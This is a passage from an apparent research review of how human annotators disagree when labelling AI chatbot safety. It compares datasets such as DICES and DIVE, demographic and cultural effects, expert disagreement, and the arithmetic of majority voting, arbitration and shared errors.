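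Some people applied extra rules about what the user had said, even when the chatbot had responded safely. The task was to rate the chatbot, so Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an operational failure, meaning a mistake in carrying out the task. Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled these replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers classify these disagreements as policy ambiguity.

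One study looked for value pluralism by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group and comparing the groups. In one conversation, the user insisted the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

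The fitted rules show where people differ, but Oesterling and colleagues decide what kind of difference it is, and that decision can be uncertain. For example, they call it policy ambiguity when individual annotators object to changing the subject, but a difference in values when Millennials object to it more than older people do. Both could be right, but the age groups might also differ because they read the same vague policy differently. The researchers acknowledge that their models reveal what annotators disagree about "but not why".

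### Telling unreliable annotators from groups with different standards

The Dawid and Skene model and its successors estimate how reliable each annotator is, but they assume that every item has one true label. If a small group consistently applies a different standard, its members look like bad annotators. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, change that assumption and give each item one true label per group. Their statistical model describes how a label comes about:

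- For each item, every group has its own true label. Before seeing any data, the model treats all possible labels as equally likely.
- Each annotator has a competence θ, the probability that they label an item properly.
- An annotator who labels properly always gives their group's true label.
- Otherwise, the annotator follows a personal habit, such as nearly always clicking "harmless", and matches the group only by chance.

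The researchers then estimate which competences, habits and group labels would best explain the labels the annotators gave. Suppose there are two possible labels, and an annotator with θ = 0.9 guesses at random when they don't know their group's label. They give the group's label with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If they say "harmful", the odds are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, that this is their group's label. If a second, equally competent member agrees, the odds rise to 361 to 1. For two annotators with θ = 0.5 who agree, the odds are only 9 to 1.

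Annotators therefore look unreliable when they often depart from their own group, and a group looks different when its reliable members agree with each other but not with outsiders. This works only if the groups are well chosen. Ivey and colleagues call any departure from the group's label "spam", so an annotator who thoughtfully disagrees with the rest of their group is rated less competent, just as a careless one is. Demographic groups may be the wrong choice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), for example, attributes experts' disagreement to their professional frameworks and norms rather than demographics.

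Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They created 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how often annotators labelled carelessly. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods all became worse at recovering the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one true label per item.

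The simulation was a favourable test for NUTMEG, because the researchers generated the data in much the same way that NUTMEG assumes labels arise. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little. A developer whose annotators mostly share a standard could therefore see group differences that don't exist.

Recovering a small group's view also takes many labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item. With five randomly chosen annotators and a 10% minority, about 59% of items (0.9⁵) get no minority label, so recruiting more annotators from the minority would be more efficient than adding labels at random.

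Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose age, gender, race and education were known. They trained classifiers on labels processed in different ways and checked how well each classifier predicted the spread of labels from new annotators. NUTMEG's labels gave the best results for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is closer to safety labelling. The researchers read the offensiveness examples and found that some people might object to an encouraging message because it contained swearing, while others might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. If people in the same group differ in this way, NUTMEG treats a real difference of judgement as unreliability.

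### What two or three labels can't show

The usual objection to all this is that most projects have too few labels per item to tell the causes apart. Chew and colleagues' model of labelling makes the problem precise. In their notation, the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on:

- μ*ⱼ*, the reading of the item that people share
- δ*ᵢⱼ*, this annotator's own stable reading of this item
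- β*ⱼ*, the item's ambiguity or difficulty
- ρ*ᵢ*, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σ*ᵢⱼₜ*, a lapse on this occasion

If each person labels each item only once, δ*ᵢⱼ* and σ*ᵢⱼₜ* both affect only that single label, and no calculation can separate them. If one annotator labels the blood-pressure answer "harmful" and another labels it "harmless", one of them could have slipped, or the two could disagree every time they labelled it. A third label doesn't help much, because a two-to-one split could come from one careless annotator or from a standard that a third of the population holds.

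The objection is strongest for single items. A project can still detect that an annotator with hundreds of labels is unusually strict, even if each item has only two labels. But to compare annotators fairly, it needs them to label some of the same items. In STAR, 286 people could form 40,755 pairs, and there were only 8,360 dialogues. With two annotators per dialogue, that is about one shared dialogue for every five pairs. Demographic matching would have made some pairs overlap more, but most would have had few or no dialogues in common.

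The simplest extra data come from asking the same people again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend this as a way to measure whether labels are stable. For the blood-pressure answer, where the first annotator said "harmful" and the second "harmless", a repeat some weeks later might turn out as follows:

| Second round | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both say "harmless" | The first annotator slipped the first time |
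| Both repeat their original labels | They read the rule differently or have different values |
| Both switch | The item is ambiguous |

Having an annotator label the same item a second time gives only a clue to whether the first label was a mistake, since people may remember their earlier answer or change their minds. People can also make the same mistake every time. Chew and colleagues describe an annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it. That person's labels would be consistent but wrong by their own standard.

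Written reasons can expose such mistakes if annotators review them later. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. Krippendorff's alpha was initially 0.35. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators had rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 when the researchers also took peers' judgements into account. Some of the apparent variation was therefore error. Self-review seems the safer filter, because peers can also reject a reasonable minority reading. Xu and colleagues note that rationales help to explain a disagreement but don't fully settle whether it was a mistake.

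Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data and concluded that stable differences between annotators mattered more than item difficulty. They caution that this doesn't prove the annotators held different but equally valid views. Two people may keep agreeing because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples, and a lasting split may separate experts from novices. They recommend collecting repeated judgements, having the same annotators label the same items, and recording people's backgrounds and how long they spend on each task.

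None of this fully separates disagreements caused by an unclear rule from those caused by different values. One inexpensive option might be to ask annotators whether the answer breaks the rule, and whether they would consider it harmful if there were no rule. If they agree on the first question and disagree on the second, the rule is clear but they don't share the values behind it. If they disagree only on the first, the wording is the more likely problem. A developer could use both questions, and a repeat round, on a sample of disputed items without relabelling the whole dataset.

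## What does disagreement reveal about contested harms?

A contested harm is one that informed people judge differently because their values, experience or expertise differ. The argument for paying attention to such disagreement goes as follows:

1. People's experience, culture or professional outlook affects which harms they notice and how much they mind them.
2. Their labels therefore follow a pattern, with members of a group leaning the same way.
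3. A single label reflects the majority on the panel, or the arbitrator, so it depends on who was recruited.
4. The developer can't see who objected, and may release outputs that harm those people.

Data can show whether labels follow such a pattern. If they do, the label depends on who is on the panel. The conclusion also assumes that the people who object to an output are the people it would harm, which isn't always true. For example, a patient may see nothing wrong with bad advice about blood-pressure tablets, while a doctor who doesn't take them may object.

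### Do people from different backgrounds label differently?

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more labels per conversation than usual so that they could compare groups. In each conversation, a person tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. For the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, the researchers recruited 123 annotators in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and had each judge all 350 conversations. They then excluded 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 labels each, from annotators in the United States and India.

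In one of the 350 conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies "Great! I will be here when you return!" *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 annotators called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black annotators, 70% (16 of 23) called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators (9 of 25). If three annotators were drawn at random, a majority would call it unsafe about 79% of the time if all three came from the Black annotators, and about 29% of the time if all three came from the White annotators.

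Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration. With groups of about 25 people, a few of the 350 conversations could show a gap this wide by chance, so the dataset as a whole is better evidence. They analysed both parts of the dataset together, with 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations, using a multilevel model that estimates the effect of demographic traits while allowing for some annotators being stricter, and some conversations worse, than others. They found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous annotators seemed especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, but there were only 10 of them.

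Another way to look for a pattern is to ask whether members of a group agree with each other more than with everyone else. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a group association index for this:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between its members and outsiders

A value of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference to agreement. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value as high.

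Rastogi and colleagues applied this index to DIVE, their dataset of ratings of generated images. They recruited 23 to 25 people in each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They chose images on which earlier annotators had been as evenly split as possible, so DIVE contains more disagreement than an ordinary sample of images.

They measured group effects as the probability that a member of one group gives a higher harm rating than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. For ethnicity and age, the table gives the pairs that they report for both questions:

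| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators higher than White | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Generation Z higher than Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the age gap is trivial, and with almost 32,000 responses even a trivial difference can be significant. The gaps narrow when people estimate how harmful others would find an image, perhaps because they are all guessing the same public's reaction. A developer who asks only about "others" would therefore record smaller differences between groups.

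A small average difference between groups can still change the outcome for particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated pairs of five-person panels 100 times per image, drawing one panel from a single group and the other from everybody else. They counted the images that the group's panel flagged and the other panel passed in at least half of the repetitions. In the bias category, there were 24 to 28 such images each for South Asian, Latinx and Black panels, or 5% to 6% of the category's 450 images. Only about six people of each ethnicity rated each image, so some of these cases may reflect those six people rather than their group.

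STAR's in-group annotators also flagged hate speech more often than out-group annotators. Together, these studies support the claim that labels follow a pattern, but it is weak on average and strong on a minority of items.

### Can group membership predict a person's label?

The same figures show why it is risky to infer a person's view from their group. In DIVE, someone who guessed that the Black member of a Black–White pair gave the higher rating would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the lynching conversation, seven of the 23 Black annotators did not choose "unsafe", and nine of the 25 White annotators did.

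In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) found a lot of variation within race-gender groups in the DICES dataset. They measured how closely each annotator's judgements tracked GPT-4's. The standard deviation was 0.107 across all annotators and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups. It should have been lower within groups if race and gender explained the differences. The evidence is indirect, because two people can track GPT-4 equally well and still disagree with each other. The groups had only about 11 members each, and Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to rule out differences between groups.

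How much demographics matter also depends on the task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, found that demographic traits predicted ratings poorly in DICES but better for toxicity, politeness and offensiveness. They also describe an earlier experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which giving a language model a description of each annotator's demographics did not help it predict that person's ratings.

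Single demographic traits may be too crude to explain disagreement, and combinations of them may explain more. Prabhakaran and colleagues summarise the DICES analysis as finding that ratings differed little by ethnicity or gender alone, but did differ when the two were combined. In DIVE, the association index was 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole, 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z and 1.30 for Black Millennials.

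But combining traits doesn't reliably produce a group with a shared view. East Asian and Latinx members of Generation X each scored 0.83, so members of each group agreed more with outsiders than with one another. After Rastogi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the two younger Black groups were the only combinations whose results remained significant.

### Culture and personal values

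Another reply is that demographics stand in for something more informative, such as culture. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both annotators' demographics and where they came from, and found only eight. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone, a set of countries whose people give similar answers in the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, knowing the zone improved predictions of annotators' ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity. In those six, it reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by about 6% on average. DIVE was one of the two datasets where it did not improve predictions.

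Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items only one culture would consider unsafe, sorting countries into four broad groups by whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether they put more weight on survival or self-expression. About 10% of items in most of the datasets qualified, or about 3% under a stricter threshold. One was an angry comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". Among annotators from countries that value self-expression, all five from traditional countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular countries did.

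The 10% figure is probably too high, because a few votes can qualify an item. For each item, the researchers estimated the probability that a majority in one cultural group would call it unsafe. They multiplied this by the probability that majorities in all the other groups would call it safe, and counted the item if the result was above 0.5. If two of three annotators in one group say "unsafe" and two of eight in the only other group do, the probabilities are about 0.69 and 0.91, assuming every underlying rate is equally likely beforehand. Their product is 0.63, so the item counts as culturally sensitive, but changing one vote in the smaller group could reverse that. On scales with several points, the researchers also usually treated any rating above the lowest as unsafe. They describe their results as a rough estimate and warn against using them to generalise about individuals.

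Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, report much larger effects. They measured disagreement on each item by its entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and highest when labels spread evenly across the options. They then split the annotators into groups and measured the disagreement left within them. For the 990-conversation part of DICES, the reduction grew as they added traits:

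| Traits used to group annotators | Reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Gender | 2% |
| Gender and ethnicity | 21% |
| Gender, ethnicity and age | 38% |
| Gender, ethnicity, age and location | 46% |
| All of these and education | 51% |

These figures greatly overstate how much the traits explain. Smaller groups reduce this measure automatically, because a person who is alone in a group can't disagree with anyone. All five traits together allow up to 120 combinations, but each conversation has only 60 to 70 labels. The problem is worse in DIVE, where Parappan and Henao report a 92% reduction. Each image has about 32 ratings for 30 possible combinations, so most groups contain one person. To find the real effect, they would have to compare each reduction with the one from random groups of the same sizes.

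A separate test compared real demographic groups with random ones by having a model predict labels on new DICES conversations. The model scored 0.74 with the real groups and 0.68 with random ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so demographic traits carry some information. Part of the gain might still come from learning how strict particular annotators are, because the conversations were new but the annotators were not.

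The DICES groups are also demographic, despite the paper's title. Parappan and Henao grouped labels by values in a different dataset, and disagreement fell by at least 85%. However, they identified the value behind each label from the reason attached to it, and a reason often reveals the label. A convincing test would measure people's values before they label anything. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which moral values or past rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did, but note that this information is expensive to collect.

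### Experts with different clinical philosophies

People in the same profession can also disagree because their professional outlooks differ. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes practising with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists worked alone, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

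Their agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Disagreement also varied with the kind of harm a response might do:

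| Potential harm | Average deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.60 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.60 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.57 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.56 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.50 |
| Supporting continued substance use | 0.48 |
| Punishing ADHD-related behaviour | 0.46 |

Disagreement was highest for hallucinations (0.602), marginally above suicidal thoughts (0.598), although Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The kinds of harm differed by at most about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed about all of them, and somewhat more about the most serious ones.

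In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure because the user might close the chat. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and gave the lowest scores overall.

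The psychiatrists differed most over boundaries. Expert C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did this, so C gave 332 of the 360 a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses to which A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2, so their average score for those responses is 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

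Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values. It also looks like the result of an unclear rule, since one more sentence in the scoring guide could have settled whether a disclaimer was required. But whoever wrote that sentence would have had to choose between A's standard and C's, and a fourth psychiatrist acting as arbitrator would face the same choice.

The study shows that training and a shared guide don't guarantee consensus. Each philosophy had only one representative, so the study can't show how common each is among psychiatrists, and some of the differences may just be personal scoring habits. The researchers argue that Expert C consistently saw the responses as both less helpful and more dangerous, citing C's high scores for harm. This reading is right only if a high score means more harm, but their description of the method says that 5 is the best score on every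 factor.

### What a majority label does to a borderline case

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies the effect of majority voting in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three online workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), every label was either "hateful" or "offensive", so the workers agreed that the post was objectionable but disagreed about how bad it was.

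Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the workers had different thresholds for hate and weren't simply careless. The workers had highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two workers labelled one of these posts differently, they had usually highlighted many of the same words, and sometimes exactly the same ones, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation. The workers may still have understood the definition of hate differently.

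The researchers then trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80% of posts with unanimous labels but on only 58% of disputed posts. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", it matched just under 60% of the time.

The drop is weaker evidence against majority labels than it seems, because the recorded majority is unreliable on these posts. Suppose that 60% of potential annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority label is "hateful" only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the label most potential annotators would choose would therefore match the recorded label on only 60% of such posts, about the same as the real classifier.

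Overconfidence is the clearer problem. When the classifier got one of these posts wrong, its average confidence was 71%, because its training labels didn't distinguish a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one. A version that learned each annotator's labels separately averaged 50% confidence on its mistakes, though it also made more of them.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, they can't separate real differences in annotators' thresholds from noise. HateXplain also has no demographic information about them, so the analysis can't show whose values the majority vote silenced, despite the paper's title.

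### Whose judgement should count?

Studies like these can show who disagrees, but not who should decide. Even a complete record of the labels leaves that open. Taking only the 13 labels for the comment about the Catholic Church, three reasonable rules give three results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every annotator equally | Not offensive (5 of 13) |
| Count each cultural group equally | Tied (one group against one) |
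| Accept any group's objection | Offensive |

One position is that the people most at risk should decide, because they bear the harm and may understand it better, as the lynching conversation suggests. STAR's demographic matching rests partly on this idea, and Movva and colleagues mention deferring to the at-risk group as one option when groups disagree. But it can be unclear who belongs to the group or speaks for it. Muhumuza and colleagues support recruiting annotators from targeted communities, but note that this asks people to read abuse directed at themselves. They want such work to be voluntary and properly paid, with content warnings and mental-health support.

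Experts are the obvious choice when a judgement depends on specialist knowledge, as with the blood-pressure answer, and they also know the developer's policy. But choosing them over the public changes many labels. In DICES, the safety experts' label differed from that of the majority of ordinary annotators on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30%, and the reverse was true on 4%. Experts aren't always stricter. In DIVE, annotators trained in safety policy passed many images that the diverse panel considered biased. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the trained annotators' demographics, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference. Experts may also disagree with each other, as the psychiatrists did.

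A third possibility is to give every member of the public an equal say. This has democratic appeal and stops a small group from deciding what a model may tell everyone else, but a minority can lose every vote about material aimed at it. A majority in DICES or DIVE isn't equivalent to a public vote, because the researchers deliberately overrepresented small groups.

Saakyan and colleagues' analysis implies a more protective rule, that one cultural group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. They count an item as a false negative if a dataset marks it safe but one group would consider it unsafe. This makes sense if missing a harm is much worse than blocking something acceptable. But a model that followed the rule strictly might refuse to write criticism of the Catholic Church, and the Church's critics would have reason to object.

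In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, to examine these conflicts. They report that safety labels contradict each other, that existing ways of merging them don't remove the contradictions, and that social welfare measures can show how much worse minorities fare. A developer could use these measures to compare rules for merging labels before adopting one, but would still have to decide how large a disadvantage is acceptable.

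It may sometimes be possible to avoid choosing. Parappan and Henao describe two forms of pluralism, in which a system either presents a range of reasonable responses or adapts to the user's values. Adapting seems appropriate when the risk falls on the user, as with the man asking about his tablets. Adapting is much harder to defend when the user wants the model to insult somebody else, because the user's values would then decide what happens to that person.

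## What can arbitration correct, by calculation, that a vote or a single annotator cannot?

Some annotation questions have a right answer, such as whether a chatbot correctly stated a drug's maximum daily dose. For these, basic probability shows how many mistakes arbitration should remove and which ones it can't. For contested harms, the same arithmetic gives only the chance that each label is chosen.

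### Items with a right answer

Suppose two annotators independently give each item a yes-or-no label, and each is right with probability *p*. If they disagree, an arbitrator decides and is right with probability *q*. There are three possible outcomes:

- Both annotators are right, with probability *p*². The final label is right.
- They disagree, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The final label is right if the arbitrator is.
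- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)². They agree, so no arbitrator sees the item and the final label is wrong.

final accuracy = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

If everyone is right 80% of the time, the accuracy of arbitration is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896. A majority vote of three such people has the same accuracy, because the third vote matters only when the first two people disagree. Arbitration uses an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of 3, but a project that votes could match this by asking for the third vote only after a disagreement.

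A more accurate arbitrator makes a real difference:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.800 | 1 |
| Majority of three | 0.896 | 3 |
| Two annotators, arbitrator right 80% of the time | 0.896 | 2.32 |
| Majority of five | 0.942 | 5 |
| Two annotators, arbitrator right 95% of the time | 0.944 | 2.32 |
| The 95% arbitrator labels everything alone | 0.950 | 1 |

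If each annotator is right with probability *p*, and the arbitrator is right about disputed items with probability *q*, arbitration is more accurate than a single annotator by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1), so the arbitrator only has to be right more than half the time. Arbitration is more accurate than a majority vote of three by 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *p*), so to improve on the vote, the arbitrator has to be more accurate than an ordinary third annotator. Only the arbitrator's accuracy on disputed items matters, and those items are probably harder than average. With *p* = 0.8, an expert who is right about 95% of all items but only 70% of disputed ones would bring the final accuracy to 0.864.

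The last row of the table weakens the case for arbitration. When two 80% annotators agree, they are right 94.1% of the time (0.64 / 0.68), so an expert who is right 95% of the time would be slightly more accurate labelling every item alone. The case for the two-stage pipeline then depends on cost. If the expert costs *c* times as much as an annotator, the pipeline costs 2 + 0.32*c* annotator fees per item, which is cheaper than using the expert for everything when *c* is above about 2.9. Another alternative is a panel of up to five annotators that stops as soon as three agree. It needs 3.63 labels per item on average, so the pipeline is cheaper than the panel when *c* is below about 5.1. With these numbers, arbitration is the cheapest of the three ways to reach 94% only if an expert costs roughly three to five times as much as an annotator. Written rationales would make arbitration more expensive.

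### Mistakes that both annotators make

Two independent annotators with 80% accuracy are both wrong on 4% of items, so even a perfect arbitrator can't raise final accuracy above 96%. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give the same 4% and warn that difficult items can push it higher. In a corpus that one of them helped build, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

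Suppose that on a tenth of items, every annotator makes the same mistake, perhaps because the chatbot has repeated a popular medical myth. On the other items, they err independently and are 80% accurate, as before. With a 95% accurate arbitrator, final accuracy falls from 0.944 to 0.9 × 0.944, or about 0.85. A perfect arbitrator would raise it only to 0.864.

Some of that fall occurs because each annotator is now right only 72% of the time. If each is still right 80% of the time overall but they share mistakes on a tenth of items, final accuracy is 0.88. The annotators then agree on 82% of items, up from 68% when their mistakes were independent, even though the final labels are less accurate.

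Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two judges have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

probability that both are wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

Two annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on a fraction 0.04 + 0.16ρ of items, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.25 doubles the unreviewed errors from 4% to 8% of items. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of pairs of language models judging false claims. The correlation between human annotators could be higher or lower, and a project can't calculate it from the labels alone.

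Asking judges about a claim and its opposite separately gives a partial check for shared errors that needs no answer key. If two judges each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. But the check misses judges who accept the false claim and reject the true one, as people with a shared blind spot would.

Adding more annotators doesn't solve the problem either. Ten annotators who share the 10% blind spot would be unanimously right on 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 9.7% of items and unanimously wrong on about 10%, so a unanimous label is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A method that used each annotator's 72% accuracy but assumed independent errors would put the odds in favour of that label at about 12,600 to 1. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that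 the problem can persist however large the panel. In one case, every judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes independence still gets a constant share of items wrong because it treats shared mistakes as strong evidence.

Judges who share a bias can agree on a wrong label, so disagreement shouldn't be the only reason to call an arbitrator. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) treats arbitration as one of several options with different costs. After each judgement, the system can accept the current label, ask someone to check it, get a fresh label, call an arbitrator or leave the item unresolved. It tracks two possible explanations for agreement, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating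 correctness and bias separately. The gain is modest, and the system is guaranteed to choose the best action only if the developer already knows how the biases work.

### A warning from diagnostic testing

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an existing one that also makes mistakes. Some use a third test, called a resolver, on the patients for whom the two results differ, and then correct the existing test's results to match. This is discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. In guidance from 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using the corrected results to estimate a test's accuracy, and gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease:

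| New test | Existing test | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 patients but are both wrong about seven of them. The resolver checks only the other nine patients and agrees with the new test on eight. This raises agreement between the two tests from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test now seems to detect 45 of 46 patients with the disease (98%), but it really detected 44 of 51 (86%), because the six patients whom both tests missed count as healthy. The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so tossing a coin to resolve the nine cases would also improve the apparent agreement, as the FDA points out.

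A project that grades its annotators against arbitrated labels makes the same mistake. In the example with the 10% blind spot, the annotators agree on 71.2% of items, and on those the final label always matches both of them. On the remaining 28.8%, the arbitrator sides with each annotator about half the time. Each annotator therefore appears to be right on 85.6% of items, when the true figure is 72%. The result would be the same whether the arbitrator was perfect or flipped a coin. The arbitrated labels are still better than one annotator's, but they can't be used to measure how accurate the annotators are.

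Researchers still report corrected figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) reports that positive agreement "improved" to 95.3% after the researchers retested discrepant samples. Tai, Chung and colleagues (2026) were more careful in *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*. They also ran a third test on the discrepant samples, but they left the original comparison unchanged and didn't use the third test to decide which of the first two was wrong.

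The FDA's remedy is to use a trustworthy standard as the resolver and to apply it to at least some of the cases where the tests agree. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found several such proposals in their review of 209 articles, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, but say these still need to be shown to remove enough of the bias.

In annotation, the equivalent is to send the arbitrator a random sample of agreed items. Suppose a project has 1,000 items and an arbitrator who is right 95% of the time on any item. The arbitrator checks 100 of the agreed labels:

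| | Independent mistakes | With the 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the annotators agree | 680 | 712 |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 40 (6%) | 136 (19%) |
| Expected overrulings in a sample of 100 | about 10 | about 22 |

Some of these overrulings are the arbitrator's own mistakes. To correct for them, the project can subtract 0.05 from the overruled share and divide by 0.90, which turns 0.22 into an estimated error rate of 19%. With a sample of 100, that estimate could easily be off by nine percentage points either way, but it can still reveal a serious problem. Checking the sample adds about a third to the work of arbitrating the 288 disputed items.

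The audit corrects only the labels it samples, so if many are wrong, the project should review more items or rewrite its guidelines. The arbitrator shouldn't know which items the annotators agreed on, and the audit will miss errors that come from a blind spot the arbitrator shares with the annotators. In a related check, *Guarding with Judgment* adjudicated the agreed labels that differed from a model's. Choosing suspicious cases probably finds more errors per check than random sampling, but it can't show how many errors remain among the labels that weren't checked.

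### When a majority can be trusted

The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it has four conditions:

1. There are two options, and one of them is correct regardless of how the group decides.
2. The group decides by majority.
3. Each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
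4. Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

Under these conditions, a majority vote among an odd number of annotators becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 1. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the probability rises from 0.896 with three annotators to 0.942 with five.

Annotators can work alone and still fail the fourth condition, independence, because they all read the same item, rule and form. If the wording of an item is misleading, it misleads all of them. Requiring independence only among equally misleading items breaks the third condition, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on the misleading ones. A more realistic version of the theorem allows for such items, and under it even a very large group can be wrong. With the 10% blind spot, a majority vote of three annotators is right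 81% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 85% of the time, and no panel can exceed 90%.

### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Condorcet's theorem treats voters as equally competent. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dropped that assumption. They were combining patient histories taken by several doctors and wanted to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers. Their method works in a loop:

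1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
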